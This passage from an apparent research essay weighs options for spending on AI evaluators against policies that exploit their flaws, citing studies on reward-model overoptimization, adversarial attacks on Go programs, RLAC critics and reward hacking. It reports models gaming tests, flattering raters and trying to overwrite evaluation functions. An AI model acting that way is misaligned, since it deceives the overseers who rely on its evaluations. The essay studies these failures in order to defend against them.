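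| Chance of a flaw-seeking optimizer | 100 flaws: A | 100 flaws: B | 1,000 flaws: A | 1,000 flaws: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.24 | 2.05 | 2.24 | 2.05 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 2.03 | 2.02 | 1.84 |
| 20% | 1.96 | 2.01 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| 50% | 1.53 | 1.95 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.82 | 1.85 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Purchase A makes every unexploited run 9.5% better, so purchase B is the better choice only if it produces a relative increase of more than 9.5% in the chance of an unexploited run. With 1,000 flaws and an optimizer certain to seek them, B makes an unexploited run about 150 times as likely, but the chance is still below 1%, so neither purchase helps much.

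B looks better as part of a longer program. If φ is 50%, patching starts to beat A once it has removed about 770 of the 1,000 flaws. A company that can pay for only 500 patches should buy A. One that can pay to remove 900 flaws would end up with 1.40 instead of A's 1.12, though at a higher price.

Sometimes the company should spend nothing on the evaluator and optimize less hard. Suppose it draws ten drafts instead of 100, and a flaw-seeking optimizer with a tenth of the search is a tenth as likely to find each flaw. An unexploited run is then worth only 1.26, but with 1,000 flaws the chance that such an optimizer exploits none of them rises from almost zero to 37%. Searching less then beats both purchases once φ exceeds about 68%, though with 100 flaws it never beats patching. Optimizing less is the best choice when flaws are numerous, the optimizer probably seeks them, and the budget is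 too small to remove most of them. It is also a reasonable temporary measure while a longer patching program is under way.

### Reward models: more data, or data from the optimized policy?

A developer can train a larger reward model, buy more comparisons of the original model's answers, or buy comparisons of answers from a policy that has already trained against the reward model. The third option shows raters how the policy has learned to exploit the reward model. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* points out that this exploitation can happen even if the raters are perfect.

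Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected such data repeatedly in a simulation, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters standing in for the raters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, and the gold model compared pairs of its answers. The researchers then trained a new reward model of 70 million parameters and optimized a small policy against it.

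In one version, each reward model was trained only on the newest comparisons, and every policy started again from the original model. The amount of training data never grew, yet the fourth-round policies performed much better than the first-round ones. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, the first-round policies had negative gold scores, while the later ones stayed positive. The improvement presumably came from where the data were collected. This result is based on four repetitions, while most of the other versions had eight.

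Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. But by the fourth round the pooled version had four times as much data, and no version used 4,000 comparisons from the original model alone, so the experiment can't show how a developer should split a fixed number of labels between the original model and later ones. Gao and colleagues found that reward models needed more than about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than guessing. If something similar held here, the 1,000 comparisons in the first round were few enough that more data of any kind would have helped a lot.

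Reward models with 160 million parameters also did consistently better than those with 70 million. With the smaller models, averaging the scores of all the reward models so far brought no significant gain over using the newest one, but with the larger models it did almost as well as pooling the data. A developer with a small reward model should probably buy labels before paying to run several models at once.

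These results favor first buying enough ordinary comparisons to make the reward model clearly better than guessing, then collecting most of the remaining comparisons on outputs from optimized policies while keeping the earlier data. For best-of-n with few samples, ordinary comparisons already cover the relevant outputs.

### Raters: more people, or people who make different mistakes?

Averaging over raters reduces only the errors they don't share. If ten raters each have an error variance of 1, a fifth of it shared, the error variance of their average is 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28. Ten more raters would lower it to 0.24. If the same money bought a reference work that halved the shared part, the variance would fall to 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.18. With only two raters, hiring two more would be better, lowering the variance from 0.6 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the reference work.

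There is more reason to pay for better-informed raters when a policy trains on their judgments, because the policy can learn to exploit weaknesses the raters share. In the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, programming students approved more wrong programs after the policy was trained, partly because the tests they wrote were simple. Ten more students with ten minutes each would probably have written similar tests. Paying for a larger set of difficult tests, or for more time per student, would have addressed this weakness directly.

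Raters who check in different ways can also catch bad answers that the others miss. Suppose 1,000 kinds of bad answer fool an ordinary rater, and a second rater who looks up every source catches 90% of them. If both have to approve an answer, 100 kinds still get through, and the chance of an exploited run in the counting model falls from 99.996% to 63%. A third kind of check that caught 90% of those 100 would lower it to 9.6%. If the second rater were instead another ordinary one who caught only 10% of the original 1,000, the chance would be 99.99%. Requiring every check to pass also rejects more good answers, so the developer has to make sure that honest work can still earn a high score.

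These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the checks fail independently. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, reports that the attack that reliably beat KataGo won only about 3% of games against two other Go programs it had never played. Using different evaluators therefore seems to offer a lot of protection against an exploit developed for one of them. But a Go player on the team needed only a few games of trial and error to adapt the strategy and beat one of the other programs frequently. Independent checks keep more of their value if the policy isn't trained against all of them, so at least one kind of rater should judge only finished policies.

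### Judges: better scores, or better-aimed checks?

Buying a stronger AI judge with a higher benchmark score makes sense if the judge will choose among a handful of answers. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predicted well how reward models would do at picking the best of 16 answers, but did little to predict the results of reinforcement learning once the reward models were decent. For training, it may be better to have a model identify the part of an answer most likely to be wrong and pay for a reliable check of that part.

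Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *RLAC*. A policy writes an answer, and a second model, the critic, identifies a likely error, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input on which a program would fail. An outside validator then checks only that point. If the critic is right, it earns the reward, and otherwise the policy does. Both models keep training, so the critic has to learn to find new mistakes as the policy changes.

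The table compares this method with others on eight-sentence biographies, using Qwen3-8B as the policy. The validator checked facts against Wikipedia.

| | Checks in training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% |
| Ready-made reward model | None | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% |
| Every fact checked | 438,949 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% |
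| RLAC | 76,800 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% |

RLAC used less than a fifth of the checks that full checking did. Its higher share of correct facts is less impressive, because its biographies contained about 0.8 fewer correct facts as well as about 0.8 fewer wrong ones. Aimed checking therefore seems to have matched full checking with far fewer checks. Across the two model sizes and two biography lengths tested, it cut the number of checks by a factor of 3.7 to 7.1. These counts leave out the cost of training and running the critic, so the method saves most when each check is expensive.

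Aiming checks at likely errors matters more as the policy improves. A check of a random fact would find an error about one time in three in the original model's biographies, but only about one time in nine after RLAC training. About eight-ninths of the money for random checks would then go to confirming correct facts.

The savings for programming are harder to interpret because the two methods trained on different numbers of problems. RLAC ran 192,000 tests in training on 2,000 problems, while the other method ran about 7.86 million on about 22,000. RLAC therefore ran 97.5% fewer tests in total but about 73% fewer per problem (96 against roughly 357). Its policies scored 0.9 points higher than the other method's from one starting model and 0.7 points higher from the other. Since running a test costs very little, the main benefit here is finding a test that exposes a bug.

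None of this works without a reliable validator. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the trained policy got 60.7% of its facts right, slightly less than the untrained model's 61.9%. A developer should therefore pay first for checks that settle a question, such as a database lookup or an expert's verdict, and then for a critic that chooses what to check. Where no affordable check can settle the question, such as whether an essay is moving, a more accurate judge may be the only option.

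### One-off and continuing spending

An evaluator that only picks among a fixed model's answers can stay useful for a long time, because its errors stay the same until the model or the questions change. A one-off reduction in its noise therefore keeps its value. An evaluator used in training loses value as the policy adapts.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured this loss by freezing the critic while the policy kept training. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. In biographies, using the smaller Qwen3-4B, only about 19% of the errors that the frozen critic proposed toward the end were real, compared with about 40% for the critic that kept training. The frozen critic had become hardly better than choosing facts at random, since about 17.5% of the facts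 in the resulting policy's test biographies were wrong.

Continued spending also has diminishing returns. For most methods in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, gains became small after three rounds, and some decline under heavy optimization remained after four. A policy that had learned to exploit its reward model was also hard to repair. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of the original model, and the reward model learned from a sample of all the data so far, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The budget for new labels should therefore include the cost of training a policy from a clean starting point.

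Dynalize improved a policy without such restarts, but it could add a penalty every five training steps. Wolf and colleagues updated their reward models only after 6,000 steps, which gave exploits much longer to become established. This difference is a plausible reason Dynalize didn't need restarts, though the two experiments differ in many other ways. If so, a developer who can inspect outputs often may need only small corrections, while one who inspects them rarely should expect to pay for restarts.

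### Does an evaluator have to withstand the policy it trains?

FAR.AI's 2023 post gives a general reason to expect these costs. Most plans for aligning AI systems rely on helper models, such as reward models, to train or check a main system. If a helper provides the main system's reward, training pushes the main system to exploit the helper's mistakes. FAR.AI argued that every machine learning system of the time had mistakes that a moderately well-funded attacker could exploit. The post's subjective estimates are a 20% chance that researchers solve this problem before AI transforms society, 45% that they solve it afterwards and 35% that they never do.

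*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* supports some work on more robust evaluators, but describes the field as crowded and its progress as modest. It more strongly favors training methods that still work when an evaluator has flaws. Its suggestions include using several independent evaluators of different kinds, limiting how far the policy moves from its starting model, and regularly resetting the policy to an earlier checkpoint before training continues with the updated evaluator. With resets, an evaluator doesn't have to resist every new exploit immediately, as long as the same one doesn't fool it repeatedly. Wolf and colleagues' results support resetting, since restarting from the original model was their most robust option.

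Critics replied that ordinary training with human feedback already tolerates flawed reward models. When the policy finds an exploit, human raters mark it down, and the reward model learns to score it lower. On this view, the reward model only has to be right about what the current policy produces, not about every possible output, and each batch of feedback permits a little more optimization. If the reward model is less robust, developers need more labels, and commercial pressure already gives them a reason to use labels efficiently. A KL penalty helps by keeping the policy from moving too far between batches.

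A FAR.AI researcher accepted much of this for tasks that people can judge, but thought the number of labels needed could be a serious obstacle. If each correction fixes only one exploit, that number might grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task, but it might grow only linearly if corrections generalize well. The process could also move from one exploit to the next without ever settling. And if people can't tell that an answer is wrong, their feedback can't correct the reward model.

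The evidence so far partly supports each side. Fresh feedback clearly helped in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, and a modest number of labels was enough. But those labels came from a gold model, so the simulation didn't test the situation that worried FAR.AI most, in which the policy can mislead the raters. In the counseling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, one round of retraining moved the policy to mostly different exploits. The disagreement is largely about how much feedback it takes to make the next stretch of optimization safe, and the amount probably varies a great deal between tasks.

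Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in 2022. He compared a child who cares about working hard with one who cares only that his mother thinks he works hard. They behave alike while young, but as the second child gets cleverer, he has more reason to look for ways to fool her. Turner argued that an AI system whose goal is a high evaluation is like the second child, and that nobody is likely to build a grader it can't fool. He concluded that developers should aim for systems that value the intended result itself.

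Turner's argument concerns what a trained system values and doesn't rule out using a grader to train it. A critic pointed out that developers still have to instill the right values somehow. If they mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and reward a system for them, it may come to value pictures. Turner answered that the values don't have to be perfect, because a system that values diamonds has no reason to look for cases where its own idea of a diamond fails. His argument is a reason not to build systems that go on treating a high evaluation as their goal. But even if he is right, an evaluator's mistakes during training can still shape what a system comes to value, so developers still have a reason to pay for accuracy.

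Turner's later work suggests that accurate outcome labels may not be enough either. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (Turner's pseudonym), reports that training on perfectly labeled outcomes can still make a model more prone to reward hacking. The model learned from answers written under a different prompt from the one it saw in training. The written reasoning behind those answers may help explain the result. According to the post's own analysis, half of that reasoning mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. An evaluator that checks only the final outcome would not penalize such reasoning.

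*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) applies a related technique in the opposite direction. The model writes answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, and training treats them as replies to a prompt that permits it. The model learns to avoid cheating even where the instructions allow it. The paper reports that this reduced flattery, code written specially to pass incorrect tests, and attempts to overwrite the evaluation function, without a more accurate reward. Since the technique changes prompts and needs no new labels, a developer could try it before paying for another round of patches.

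### What to measure before paying

A developer can test a purchase most directly by buying a little of it, optimizing against the old and the new evaluator, and comparing the true value of the results. The developer needs to use the same kind and amount of optimization as planned for actual use, and to judge the results with people or checks that played no part in training.

In the budget example, such a test would usually detect option A's gain of 0.2 after experts had judged about 200 winning answers from each evaluator, provided the experts' own errors were small. Option B's gain is harder to detect because a flaw affects a whole training run. Even if patching lowers the chance of an exploited run from 63% to 10%, detecting the difference reliably takes about a dozen runs with each evaluator, and few developers could afford that many at full scale.

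They can instead measure how much compute, or how many expert checks, it takes to find the next flaw. A tester starts a new search against the evaluator and continues until it finds an output that scores higher than honest work but is worth less. In FAR.AI's Go experiments, a new attacker could win decisively against the original KataGo after as little as 0.3% of the training that the program itself had received. Against a version hardened against attack, it needed about 6%. The defense increased the training needed to find an exploit about twentyfold, which is real progress, but the attacker still needed far less training than the program.

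The amount of search needed to find a flaw also helps to tell the two cases in the budget example apart. With p = 1%, a search finds the first flaw after about a tenth of a run on average if the evaluator has 1,000 flaws, and after about a full run if it has 100. Three separate searches, each a tenth as long as a run, would find at least one flaw 95% of the time with 1,000 flaws and only 26% of the time with 100. Finding nothing would therefore be good evidence that the evaluator doesn't have 1,000 flaws.

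The tester should repeat the search after each batch of patches. If the cost of finding the next flaw hardly changes, the developer is probably still on the flat part of the curve and must choose between funding a much longer program, looking for a cause that many flaws share, and optimizing less. If that cost is approaching the cost of a full training run, further patches are likely to be worth far more than the earlier ones. The search must be at least as capable as the policy the evaluator will face, because a weak tester may find no flaws in an evaluator that a stronger optimizer would exploit immediately.
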